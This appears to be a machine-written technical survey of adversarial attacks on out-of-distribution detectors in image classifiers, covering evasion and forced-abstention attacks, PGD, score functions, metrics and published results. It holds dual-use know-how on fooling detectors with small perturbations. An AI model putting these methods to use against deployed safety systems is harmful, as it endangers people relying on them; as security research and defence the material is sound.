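# Attacks on out-of-distribution detectors: evading them and triggering them

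## How detectors send inputs to a fallback, and the two ways to attack them

An out-of-distribution detector checks whether an input resembles the data a machine-learning model was trained on. A classifier gives an answer for any input. A traffic-sign classifier with no "none of these" option, for example, will label a photograph of a mailbox as a traffic sign. Classifiers can also give such answers a high probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier, it gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%.

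Researchers call an input *in-distribution*, or familiar, if it is the kind the model trained on, and *out-of-distribution*, or novel, if it is not. When the detector classes an input as novel, the system abstains, meaning it does not act on its own prediction. Its fallback is to hand the input to a human reviewer or a simpler model, refuse, or come to a safe stop.

An outsider who can influence the detector can therefore influence whether the system acts or uses its fallback. The outsider can alter a novel input so that the detector accepts it (an *evasion attack*), or alter a familiar input so that the detector rejects it and the system uses its fallback unnecessarily (a *triggering attack*). Some papers call triggering "forced abstention" or a "score-minimising attack".

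### From input to fallback

In a car that reads road signs, for example, the camera produces an image, stored as a long list of numbers between 0 and 1. The model turns that list into one raw number, called a logit, for each type of sign it was trained to recognize, and predicts the sign with the largest logit. A scoring function S then computes a single number S(x) for the image x from the logits or from an earlier layer of the model. Papers differ on whether a high score means the input is familiar or unfamiliar; here it always means familiar.

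If S(x) reaches a fixed threshold τ, the car acts on the prediction and brakes for the stop sign. If S(x) falls below τ, the car ignores the prediction and uses its fallback. In the driving case described in *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), the car alerts the driver and hands over control. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists other responses: rejecting the input, asking a person to verify it, or adapting the model to the new data.

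Developers usually set τ using only familiar data. According to *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), they commonly choose a threshold that accepts a high share of familiar inputs, such as 95%. For one detector, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes choosing a tolerable false-alarm rate, scoring every example in a reference set, sorting the scores, and placing the threshold so that this share of the examples falls outside it. With 1,000 reference images and a 5% rate, the detector rejects the 50 least typical images. About one in twenty familiar inputs therefore goes to the fallback even without an attack, and the procedure doesn't control how many novel inputs the detector accepts.

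### Four ways to compute the score

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities that add up to one, and the score is the largest of them:

S(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline detection score, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still calls it hard to beat. Its weakness is that it depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

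The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps the overall size of the logits as well:

S(x) = T · log Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

T is a constant called the temperature, often set to 1. Strictly, this score is the negative of the energy, so a higher score means a more familiar input. In one example, a familiar photograph and a novel one had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, which are nearly useless for telling them apart, while their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

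A different family measures distance inside the model. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance, an ordinary distance rescaled by how much the data vary in each direction. Write h(x) for the model's internal features of the image, μ_k for the average features of class k in the training data, and C for the covariance matrix that records the variation:

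S(x) = max over k of −(h(x) − μ_k)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

An image close to the centre of some known class scores near zero, and an image far from all of them scores very low.

Nearest-neighbour detectors work without assuming that each class forms a neat cluster around its average. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) rescales every image's features to length one and measures the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example. The score is the negative of that distance.

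None of these detectors is very reliable, even on inputs that nobody has manipulated. Liu and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tested it on six sets of novel images. With thresholds set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the softmax score accepted an average of 51% of the novel images and the energy score accepted 33%.

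### The two attacks, stated exactly

Let δ be the change that the attacker adds to the input x. Usually, δ may change each input value by at most ε, the perturbation budget, and the result must still be a valid image. Within these limits, the two attacks choose δ for opposite purposes, either to make the detector accept an out-of-distribution input or to make it flag an in-distribution one.

- **Evasion.** For a novel x, choose δ to make S(x + δ) as large as possible. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) ≥ τ.
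- **Triggering.** For a familiar x, choose δ to make S(x + δ) as small as possible. The attack succeeds if S(x + δ) < τ.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, call these the outlier attack and the inlier attack, and give a driving example of each. In the outlier attack, a slightly altered mailbox passes the detector, and the classifier labels it a stop sign. In the inlier attack, the detector rejects a slightly altered stop sign, so the car does not respond to it as a stop sign. The budget keeps the alteration small enough that any human would still see a mailbox, so the correct decision does not change. Ordinary digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, and a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels, about 3% of the range. Chen and colleagues mostly used 1/255, a single level.

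Both attacks differ from the usual adversarial attack, which makes a classifier give the wrong label. A triggering attack can leave the predicted label correct, since the system never acts on it, and the input in an evasion attack has no correct label. Attacks that target only the label also tend not to trigger the detector. When Chen and colleagues altered CIFAR-10 images to change the label, with a budget of 1/255, the softmax detector rejected about 11% of them. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, it rejected 0.06%. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that attacked images even scored as more familiar than clean ones, because the attack made the model very confident in the wrong class.

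An attacker can also try to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once by adding the detector's score, with some weight, to the attack's objective. *TriScore* (2026) reports such a test of its own detector on four image models, at a threshold that rejects 5% of familiar inputs. An attack on the label alone left between 16% and 77% of images misclassified and undetected. With the best weight, the figure was between 86% and 99%. With too much weight on the detector, it fell to between 15% and 24%, so the two aims compete.

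### How an attacker finds the change

The standard method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied. The gradient of the score lists, for every input value, how S would respond to a tiny increase. The attacker starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

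x_new = Π( x_old ± α · sign(∇S(x_old)) )

The plus sign is for evasion and the minus sign is for triggering. The rule moves every input value by the same small amount α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The projection Π then brings back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid range. Mądry and colleagues wrote the rule with the classifier's loss, which measures how wrong the label is. Karunanayake and colleagues explain that an attack on a detector uses the detector's score instead.

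Chen and colleagues used substitutes for the softmax score for the same purposes. In ten steps, their attack could trigger the detector by pushing the model's probabilities towards an even spread over all classes, or evade it by pushing them towards a single class.

PGD searches for a change to the input that defeats the detector, and it can miss one that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better, though it does not rule out isolated points where the loss is far higher. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack. If PGD fails against a detector, another attack may still succeed. Only a *certificate*, a proof that no change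 within the budget can alter the detector's decision on a given input, rules this out.

### A worked example with a linear score

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a very simple model to explain why such small changes matter, and the same reasoning applies to detectors.

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant, S(x) = w·x + b. An image of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values. Let the average size of a weight, ignoring its sign, be 0.01, and let ε be 8/255, or about 0.0314. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every value then contributes in the same direction, and the total is

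3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

Reversing every sign lowers the score by the same 0.96, provided no change pushes a value past the end of its range. Random noise has a much smaller effect. If all the weights have size 0.01 and each value moves up or down by ε with equal probability, the contributions mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.017. The attacker does better by coordinating the changes across thousands of values so that their contributions add up, and this advantage grows with the number of values.

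If the threshold τ is 2.0, a novel input that scores 1.4 should go to the fallback, but the attack raises its score to 2.36 and the system acts on it. A familiar input that scores 2.5 should pass, but the attack lowers its score to 1.54 and the system abstains. The obvious remedy is to move the threshold.

| Threshold τ | Novel input, 1.4 raised to 2.36 | Familiar input, 2.5 lowered to 1.54 | Evasion works on novel inputs scoring at least | Triggering works on familiar inputs scoring below |
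|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | accepted | accepted | 0.54 | 2.46 |
| 2.0 | accepted | rejected | 1.04 | 2.96 |
| 2.4 | rejected | rejected | 1.44 | 3.36 |

No setting of τ reduces both exposures at once. A stricter threshold of 2.4 stops this evasion attack but exposes more familiar inputs to triggering, while a looser one of 1.5 stops this triggering attack but makes evasion possible for novel inputs that were previously out of the attacker's range. Blocking both attacks would require familiar and novel scores to be at least 1.93 apart, twice the most an attacker can shift a score, with τ in the middle of the gap. The alternative is to change the score so that small changes to the input affect it less.

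Real detectors are nonlinear, so the gradient changes as the input moves. PGD therefore takes repeated steps and recomputes the gradient at each one.

### What the attacker knows and can touch

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's internals and can compute gradients directly. A *black-box* attacker sees only outputs, perhaps only whether the fallback came on. Many levels of knowledge lie between these two. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) lists what an attacker may or may not know: the training data, the features in use, the learning algorithm, the exact parameters, and the feedback the system gives to test queries.

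Keeping the parameters secret offers limited protection, because an attacker can use a transfer attack, which means working out the change on a different model and then using it against the target. The images from TriScore's attack also evaded five other detectors, including the softmax and energy scores, at least 99% of the time, although the attack had not targeted them.

An *adaptive* attack is designed against the specific defence in place, and a detector's results against attacks that ignore it deserve very little weight. Lee and colleagues presented the Mahalanobis score as a detector of adversarial images as well as novel ones. It caught 95.8% of images from one well-known label attack while still accepting 95% of normal images, but that attack took no account of the detector. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), a Mahalanobis detector at first flagged every image in a heavily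 altered set. Once the attack's objective included a small penalty for distance, the detector flagged none, and the attack on the classifier still succeeded at least 99% of the time.

Attackers differ in their access to the input as well as in what they know. An attacker with access to the digital file can set every pixel value exactly, as the ε budget assumes. An attacker at the sensor changes the signal before it becomes a file, for instance by shining light into the lens. An attacker in the physical scene may only be able to place a sticker or an object, which has to work across different distances, angles and weather. A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount, so a detector that withstands small changes to every pixel may not withstand a sticker.

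Evasion and triggering, as defined above, happen while the trained model is in use and don't change it. Other attacks corrupt what the model learns. The distinction is less clear for detectors that keep updating themselves from the inputs they receive. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested one such detector with no check on what entered its memory. At least 91% of the stored examples were of the wrong kind at every attack strength, including when the attacker changed nothing.

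### Integrity and availability

Computer security has long distinguished these two harms. Biggio and colleagues, who had spam filters, biometric locks and intrusion detectors in mind, describe an *integrity* violation as one that lets the attacker reach something the classifier protects, and an *availability* violation as one that denies legitimate users access to it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also sorts attacks by the attacker's goals. In slides on the subject, Apostol Vassilev, one of the taxonomy's authors, describes an availability breakdown as a disruption of timely and reliable access to the model, and an integrity violation as an attack that causes incorrect output.

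Evading an out-of-distribution detector is an integrity violation because the system acts on an input it should not have acted on. Attackers have a motive to evade the detector when it would otherwise stop their inputs. Karunanayake and colleagues mention fraud detection and malware scanning, where a new kind of fraud or a new malicious program is a novel input that should reach a human analyst.

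Triggering is an availability violation, in which the attacker wants the system to stop making predictions rather than to make a particular one. A competitor might want a rival's service to look unreliable, an extortionist might demand payment to stop, and a fraudster might want to overload the review team with harmless cases so that a fraudulent one gets through. The harm depends on how much time and money the fallback takes. Triggering may also be harder to notice than evasion, because the system is designed to abstain and a forced abstention can look like an ordinary one in the logs.

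### Measuring success

Researchers mainly use two measures of detector performance. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random novel one. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of novel inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

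An operator under attack needs two other numbers, both measured at the threshold τ already in use. The *evasion rate* is the share of attacked novel inputs that the detector accepts. The *false-trigger rate* is the share of attacked familiar inputs that it rejects.

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 supplies them. Hendrycks and Gimpel favoured AUROC because it needs no threshold, which is sensible for comparing detectors in general but a serious gap here. In the earlier linear example, if every familiar input scores 2.5, every novel one scores 1.0, and τ is 2.0, AUROC is 100%. Suppose an attacker then alters every familiar input to trigger the detector, and their scores drop to 1.54. Those scores are still above 1.0, so AUROC remains 100% and FPR95 remains zero. But they are now below τ, so the detector rejects every input and the false-trigger rate is 100%.

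FPR95 misleads in the other direction when both attacks run together, because its threshold is set from the attacked data. Suppose τ = 2.0 accepts 95% of clean familiar inputs. If triggering lowers all the familiar scores by 0.96, the threshold that accepts 95% of them falls to 1.04. A novel input that the attacker has raised from 0.2 to 1.16 then counts as accepted, although the deployed detector, which still uses τ = 2.0, would reject it. FPR95 also can't show any change in the false-trigger rate, because it fixes that rate at 5% by definition.

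Chen and colleagues report that when both kinds of input were attacked at ε = 1/255, the softmax score's AUROC on traffic signs fell from 98.45% to 73.27% and its FPR95 rose from 1.13% to 97.59%. Under this one attack, the detector looks damaged but working if judged by AUROC alone, and worthless if judged by FPR95 alone. We can't work out from either figure how many stop signs would have gone to the fallback at a threshold chosen before the attack. The results in *TriScore* and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* are closer to what an operator would see, because they are counted at a threshold tied to a 5% false-alarm rate.

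Even the fixed-threshold rates cover only the inputs that the attacker can alter. Suppose a detector normally rejects 5% of familiar inputs, and an attacker can alter 1% of them, causing 80% of the altered inputs to be rejected. The overall rejection rate rises from 5% to 5.75%. That increase is a nuisance for a review team with spare hours, but if the altered inputs all come from the same junction or customer, the overall rate hides that 80% of them are rejected.

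## Experiments that make novel inputs pass as familiar

Researchers have known how to evade the common detectors since at least 2019, often with changes too small for a person to notice. The main experiments, which date from 2019 to 2022, used small photographs, and most gave the attacker full knowledge of the model. Their headline results are hard to compare because some experiments altered only novel images, while others also altered familiar ones.

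### Raising the model's confidence

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, attacked two detectors that treat a confident prediction as a sign of a familiar input. The first, ODIN, refines the softmax score by dividing every logit by a temperature of 1,000 before computing the probabilities and by nudging each input slightly in the direction that raises its score. The second was a confidence-calibrated classifier, trained with synthetic novel images to spread its probability evenly when an input is unfamiliar. Both models were trained on CIFAR-10, and both detection thresholds accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

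The attacker knew the models' internals and ran PGD for 100 steps. For each novel image, the attacker picked a CIFAR-10 class at random and raised the model's probability for that class. A confidence-based detector accepts an image if the model assigns high confidence to any class, so an attacker who succeeds also chooses the label the system acts on.

Before the attack, ODIN detected more than 78% of the images in every novel set. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 16/255, about 6% of the pixel's range, ODIN missed 97.4% of altered pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 98.7% of altered photographs from the internet. When the limit was half that, it missed 68.8% and 81.6%, respectively.

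The confidence-calibrated classifier seemed more robust. It missed 16.5% of unaltered ImageNet pictures, 46.4% of those altered by up to 8/255, and 47.5% at 16/255. Even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on changes, the miss rate did not approach 100%. With no limit, an attacker could replace the novel picture with a CIFAR-10 photograph that the detector accepts, so acceptable images exist that the attack failed to find. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that the model's gradients gave too little information to guide PGD. Whatever the cause, the 47.5% reflects how well this search worked, and a better one could raise it.

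Results also depended on the starting image. When the attack started from random noise, ODIN missed none of the altered images at 8/255 and only 4.2% at 16/255, but it missed nearly all of them on a model with a different architecture. Testing only noise on the first model would therefore have made the detector look robust.

Adversarial training, which teaches a model to label attacked training images correctly, did not solve the problem either. On a CIFAR-10 model trained this way, an attack of size 8/255 produced the attacker's chosen label for 22.9% of familiar photographs, 44.9% of ImageNet pictures and 87.9% of noise images. The training had covered only familiar images and small changes to them. The test included no detector, but the model gave the successful noise images an average probability of 86%, and a softmax detector added to the model would base its score on those same confident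 predictions.

### Why a distance score does not escape

A distance score doesn't use the model's confidence, so an attack that only raises confidence may not fool it. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote a separate attack for the Mahalanobis score. The version they attacked takes a weighted sum of distances measured at several layers of the network and converts it into a probability that the image is familiar. Their attack uses PGD to raise that probability for a novel image.

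This works because the detector measures distance between features, and the pixels determine the features. With h(x), μ_k and C as defined earlier, and k as the nearest class, the gradient of the single-layer score is

∇S(x) = −2 J(x)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_k)

where J(x) records how much each feature responds to each input value. Steps along this gradient move the image's features towards the average of class k. The image itself doesn't have to look any more like that class.

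Suppose a detector uses a single feature, computed like the score in the earlier linear example, so that a budget of 8/255 can shift it by 0.96. If the feature's variance within a class is 0.25 and a novel image lies 2.0 from the class average, the image's score is −2.0²/0.25 = −16. The attack reduces that distance to 1.04, which raises the score to −1.04²/0.25, or about −4.3. A detector with its threshold at −5 would reject the original image and accept the altered one. Real networks have many features, and one set of pixel changes has to move them all, so the gain on each is usually smaller. The same reasoning applies to nearest-neighbour scores, since an attacker can also move the features towards individual training examples.

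In CIFAR-10 tests by Chen and colleagues, a ten-step attack with a budget of 1/255 cut the Mahalanobis score's AUROC from 88.5% to 32.5% and the softmax score's from 91.6% to 10.3%. The Mahalanobis score held up a little better, but not well enough to be useful. At 4/255, both AUROCs were close to or below 1%. The tests altered familiar and novel images together, so these figures don't show how much of the drop was due to evasion.

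### Three attacks on novel images alone

The same five researchers isolated evasion in a second paper. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, left the familiar images alone, so the attack could not move the threshold that accepts 95% of them. Under these conditions FPR95 is a true evasion rate. They compared three attacks:

- **Small changes.** A white-box attacker runs PGD for 40 steps with a budget of 8/255.
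- **Corruptions.** A black-box attacker makes 75 damaged versions of each image, using 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effect and digital artefact at five strengths each, and keeps the version that the detector scores as most familiar.
- **Both combined.** The attacker picks the best corrupted version and then runs PGD on it.

The table gives the share of novel images that each detector accepted, averaged over six novel datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Outlier Exposure trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a large collection of unrelated images.

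| Detector | Unaltered | Corruptions | Small changes | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ODIN | 21.7% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 27.0% | 91.9% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |

Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, so the decimals in their results mean little. But the gaps between the results on unaltered and attacked images are far too large to come from variation between runs.

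Outlier Exposure was easily the best of the four on unaltered images, but small changes to the images made it useless. Its good performance on ordinary novel inputs did not predict this failure.

The corruption attack is weaker but probably more worrying for an operator, because it needs neither gradients nor scores. An attacker who learns only whether the system accepted an image could submit the 75 versions one by one until one is accepted. At a fixed threshold, the evasion rate would be the same as with access to the scores. This can take up to 75 attempts per image, so a limit on attempts would make the attack less effective.

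The attack also gains less than 75 independent chances would give. If each version had an independent 3.7% chance of acceptance, about 94% of images would have at least one accepted version. For Outlier Exposure, only 56% did, presumably because versions of the same picture tend to pass or fail together. The results also depend on the kind of familiar data. When it was photographs of house numbers, the attack raised the evasion rate for Outlier Exposure from 0.6% to only 23.4%.

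ODIN appears in both sets of experiments, and the comparison shows how much depends on the attack. At the same 8/255 budget, with the same type of network and the same 95% acceptance rate, Sehwag and colleagues evaded it with 69% to 82% of real pictures, and *ATOM* reports nearly 100% with fewer steps. The attackers' objectives probably explain much of this. Dividing by a temperature of 1,000 makes ODIN's score depend almost entirely on how far the largest of the K logits stands above their average:

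S(x) ≈ 1/K + (z_max − z_average) / (1,000 K)

The objective in *ATOM* keeps rising as this gap widens. Sehwag and colleagues raised the probability of one chosen class, and once that probability is close to 1, widening the gap barely increases it. The test images and trained models also differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, an evaluator who had run only the earlier attack would have concluded that ODIN stopped about a quarter of altered images at this budget.

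### Stronger image models

These detectors used fairly small convolutional networks, so a stronger model might have given a score that was harder to attack. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested this with a vision transformer, a newer type of image model that had produced some of the best detection results. They also tested OpenGAN, which trains a separate network to tell familiar images from novel and computer-generated ones. That network takes either the pixels or another model's features as input. CIFAR-10 was again the familiar data, and eight other datasets served as novel data. The white-box attack ran PGD for ten steps from a single random start, with a budget of 8/255.

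They report AUROC for attacks on novel images alone, which doesn't give an evasion rate but does set a minimum for it. Suppose the threshold accepts 95% of familiar images. Any novel image that the detector rejects must then score lower than at least 95% of familiar ones. If a is the share of altered novel images that get through, AUROC is at least 0.95 × (1 − a), and therefore

a ≥ 1 − AUROC / 0.95

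The last column below applies this formula to the published figures.

| Detector | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, novel images altered | Evasion rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, softmax | 97.5% | 17.2% | 82% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 49.5% | 48% |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1% | 42.5% | 55% |
| OpenGAN on pixels | 81.8% | 0.8% | 99% |

A detector that was near-perfect on unaltered images let through roughly half or more of the altered ones under a fairly weak attack. An AUROC of 17.2% means that an altered novel image usually scored as more familiar than a real familiar one. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues altered the familiar images too, the vision transformer's softmax AUROC fell to 0.2%, but this figure mixes evasion with triggering.

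The eight novel datasets included handwritten digits, birds and flowers, many of which look nothing like CIFAR-10's vehicles and animals. Near-out-of-distribution detection is harder because the novel classes resemble the familiar ones, so their scores start closer together. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) examined strong detectors for this task. Azizmalayeri and colleagues cite this paper and *ATOM* for the finding that a small change can push an image across the detector's boundary in either direction.

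Since then, many developers have moved to large vision-language models such as CLIP, which compares a picture with written descriptions. *FPT-Noise* (2025) describes how PGD can find small changes that make CLIP choose the wrong label. A detector that scored pictures by how well they match the names of the known classes would rely on the same network, so an attacker could follow its gradient too. That makes evasion likely, but the rate at which an attack changes the labels of familiar pictures doesn't measure how often it would make a detector accept novel ones. The same limit applies to the 2026 attack in *TriScore*, which also aimed to change the classifier's label. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), which proposes a newer defence, still cites the older results from *ATOM* and from Azizmalayeri and colleagues.

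### What a robust detector is supposed to do

Many detectors are *post-hoc*, meaning that developers add them to a model after training. Papers can mean different things when they call such a detector robust. Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish between correctly telling familiar inputs from novel ones when someone attacks the detector, and using a single method to handle both novel inputs and attacks on the classifier's label. A detector can do well at one of these tasks and badly at the other.

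The two meanings conflict when an attacker alters a familiar photograph to change its label. If the detector is supposed to catch attacks of every kind, it is right to reject the photograph. Chen and colleagues instead count a rejection as a mistake, because a slightly altered photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat.

Testing with the wrong attack can also make a detector look more robust than it is. OSAD, a defence for systems that must recognize unknown classes, was originally evaluated with attacks on the classifier. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that test and found an AUROC of 81.3%. When they attacked the detector's own score instead, the AUROC fell to 54.4%, close to chance. These tests altered familiar photographs, so they measured triggering, but the same problem can affect tests of evasion.

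### The rule that changes must be small

Nearly all of these experiments limit how much each pixel may change. Azizmalayeri and colleagues object that the limit of 1/255 used by Chen and colleagues makes the test too easy for the detector, because people don't notice a change of 8/255 either. But it's doubtful that evasion experiments need such a limit at all.

The limit on the size of changes keeps the correct answer from changing. This matters in ordinary adversarial attacks because a heavily altered cat could really become a dog. With a novel input, the correct answer stays the same under much larger changes. A mailbox with green stripes or a poster on it is still not a stop sign, so the detector should reject it, and the attacker may use either change. Chen and colleagues define the permitted changes as all those that preserve an image's meaning, but they test only small ones and leave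 other kinds to future work.

Sehwag and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a limit on how much the starting image can be changed. An attacker may want to preserve the image's content, for example so that a harmless picture doesn't show visible signs of tampering. A limit also lets researchers measure how close successful attacks are to ordinary novel images. Both reasons are reasonable, but the second concerns researchers rather than attackers, and the first applies only when someone will look at the input or the attacker cares about its content. Even then, pixel distance may be the wrong measure. A malicious program has to keep working after it is altered, and limiting the change to each byte is neither necessary nor sufficient to ensure that.

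They dropped the limit in a test with traffic signs. They designed custom signs that could look like anything within a fixed outline, printed them and photographed them under a range of physical conditions. A classifier that was 98.5% accurate on ordinary test images gave the signs the attacker's chosen label 95.2% of the time. The test had no separate out-of-distribution detector, so 95.2% is not an evasion rate. However, the classifier was highly confident in its labels, and a softmax detector accepts inputs that are classified with high confidence.

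An attacker may not need to alter the input. The softmax detector in *ATOM* accepted 50.5% of unaltered novel images. If the results for different objects were independent, an attacker with five to choose from would have a 97% chance that at least one would pass. Against Outlier Exposure, which accepted 3.7%, the attacker would need 19 objects for an even chance. These figures are rough because real objects of the same type would tend to pass or fail together.

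In other ways, the standard experiments make the attack easier than it would be in practice. The PGD attacks assume full access to the model and exact control over every pixel, and someone who puts an object in front of a camera has neither. The detector tests by Sehwag and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues also used images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Larger images give the attacker more values to change, which made the attack stronger in the earlier linear example, but the detectors for them run on different models. A percentage measured on CIFAR-10 therefore can't be assumed to hold for a road camera or a hospital scanner.

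## Experiments that make familiar inputs trigger the fallback

An attacker who wants to trigger the fallback starts from a familiar input, which the system should have handled itself, and follows the same gradient as in an evasion attack but in the opposite direction. Few experiments measure this attack separately. Most of these report how well the detector still ranks its inputs, which doesn't show how many familiar inputs it would reject at a fixed threshold.

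### Lowering confidence while every label stays right

A softmax detector can reject an input that the model labels correctly. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.97 for "cat" and 0.03 for "dog", and the detector's threshold is 0.80. An attack that changes the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45 leaves the label correct, but the higher probability is now below the threshold, so the photograph goes to the fallback. Triggering the fallback can take a smaller change to the image than changing the label, because the image only has to move close to the boundary between the two classes, not across it.

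Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, used this principle to build an attack called ACE. They designed it for systems that abstain when a prediction is likely to be wrong, rather than when an input is novel, but the score and threshold work the same way. For each image, ACE takes one step along the gradient of the model's confidence, downwards if the model's label is right and upwards if it is wrong. If the step changes the label, ACE halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times. The model therefore gives every image the same label as before, but tends to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

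The tests used the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The last column below gives EfficientNet-B0's error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all possible thresholds. The black-box attacker computed gradients on ten other models and queried the target model only for its labels.

| Attacker | Largest change per value | Accuracy on all images | Average error among accepted predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
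| None | 0 | 77.67% | 6.9% |
| Black-box | 0.005 | 77.67% | 18.5% |
| Black-box | 0.05 | 77.67% | 30.1% |
| White-box | 0.0005 | 77.67% | 29.2% |
| White-box | 0.005 | 77.67% | 55.3% |

The strongest attack did almost as much damage as is mathematically possible. The worst ranking puts every wrong prediction above every right one. If a model gets a share e of its labels wrong, this ranking gives an average error of e + e · ln(1/e), which is 55.8% for this model. A user who asked for only the most confident fifth of the predictions would have received almost only wrong ones.

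The changes were tiny, since 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1 is just over one of the 256 colour levels. The smaller white-box budget, 0.0005, is about an eighth of a level. An ordinary image file can't store a change that small, so an attacker using this budget would need access to the pixel values after the system has decoded the image.

The model's overall accuracy stayed at 77.67% throughout, so monitoring it would not reveal the attack. Accuracy among the accepted predictions is more revealing. Galil and El-Yaniv also attacked SelectiveNet, a network that learns its own rejection rule. In one version, overall accuracy stayed at 93.54% while the error rate among accepted images rose from 0.67% to 8.29%. This comparison does not measure extra abstentions, because they held the share of accepted images constant.

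ACE lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, so it is also not a pure triggering attack. To tell right answers from wrong ones, the attacker needs the true labels, which Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge as a weakness. An attacker who only wants abstentions can lower every score without knowing the labels. The most direct sign of such an attack would be a rise in the abstention rate, which an accuracy monitor doesn't track.

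Adversarial training halved the average error under the weaker white-box attack, from 29.2% to 14.5%, but made no useful difference under the stronger one. Galil and El-Yaniv suspect that adversarial training concentrates on changes large enough to alter the label, and so doesn't prepare a model for smaller ones.

### Attacking each side separately

Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*, attacked both familiar and novel inputs, which allows a direct comparison of triggering and evasion. They tested four Dirichlet-based models, which output a number α for each class that is roughly a count of the evidence for that class. Dividing each α by the total gives the class probabilities. The outputs (90, 5, 5) and (1.8, 0.1, 0.1) give the same probabilities (90%, 5% and 5%), but their totals are 100 and 2. The low total marks the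 second input as unfamiliar.

The detector's score came from the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is. This entropy is high for unfamiliar inputs, so its negative corresponds to S(x). The attacker used PGD to raise the entropy of familiar CIFAR-10 photographs or to lower that of novel pictures of house numbers. Kopetzki and colleagues limited the total length of the change rather than the change to each pixel. The table uses a length of 0.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over the image, each value changes by about 2.3 colour levels.

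The figures are areas under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, this area measures how well the detector ranks inputs, but its value for random guessing depends on the mix of familiar and novel images. Under larger attacks, the scores of two of the models fell to 15.4% and stayed there, so that is probably the lowest possible score for this mix.

| Model | No attack | Familiar images altered | Novel images altered |
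|---|---|---|---|
| PostNet | 81.8% | 22.4% | 23.3% |
| PriorNet | 54.4% | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| DDNet | 82.8% | 28.9% | 20.8% |
| EvNet | 80.3% | 21.7% | 34.6% |

Attacks that made familiar inputs look unfamiliar harmed PostNet and PriorNet slightly more than evasion attacks did, EvNet much more, and DDNet less. Tests of ROSS, a later hardened detector, also measure the effects of both kinds of attack.

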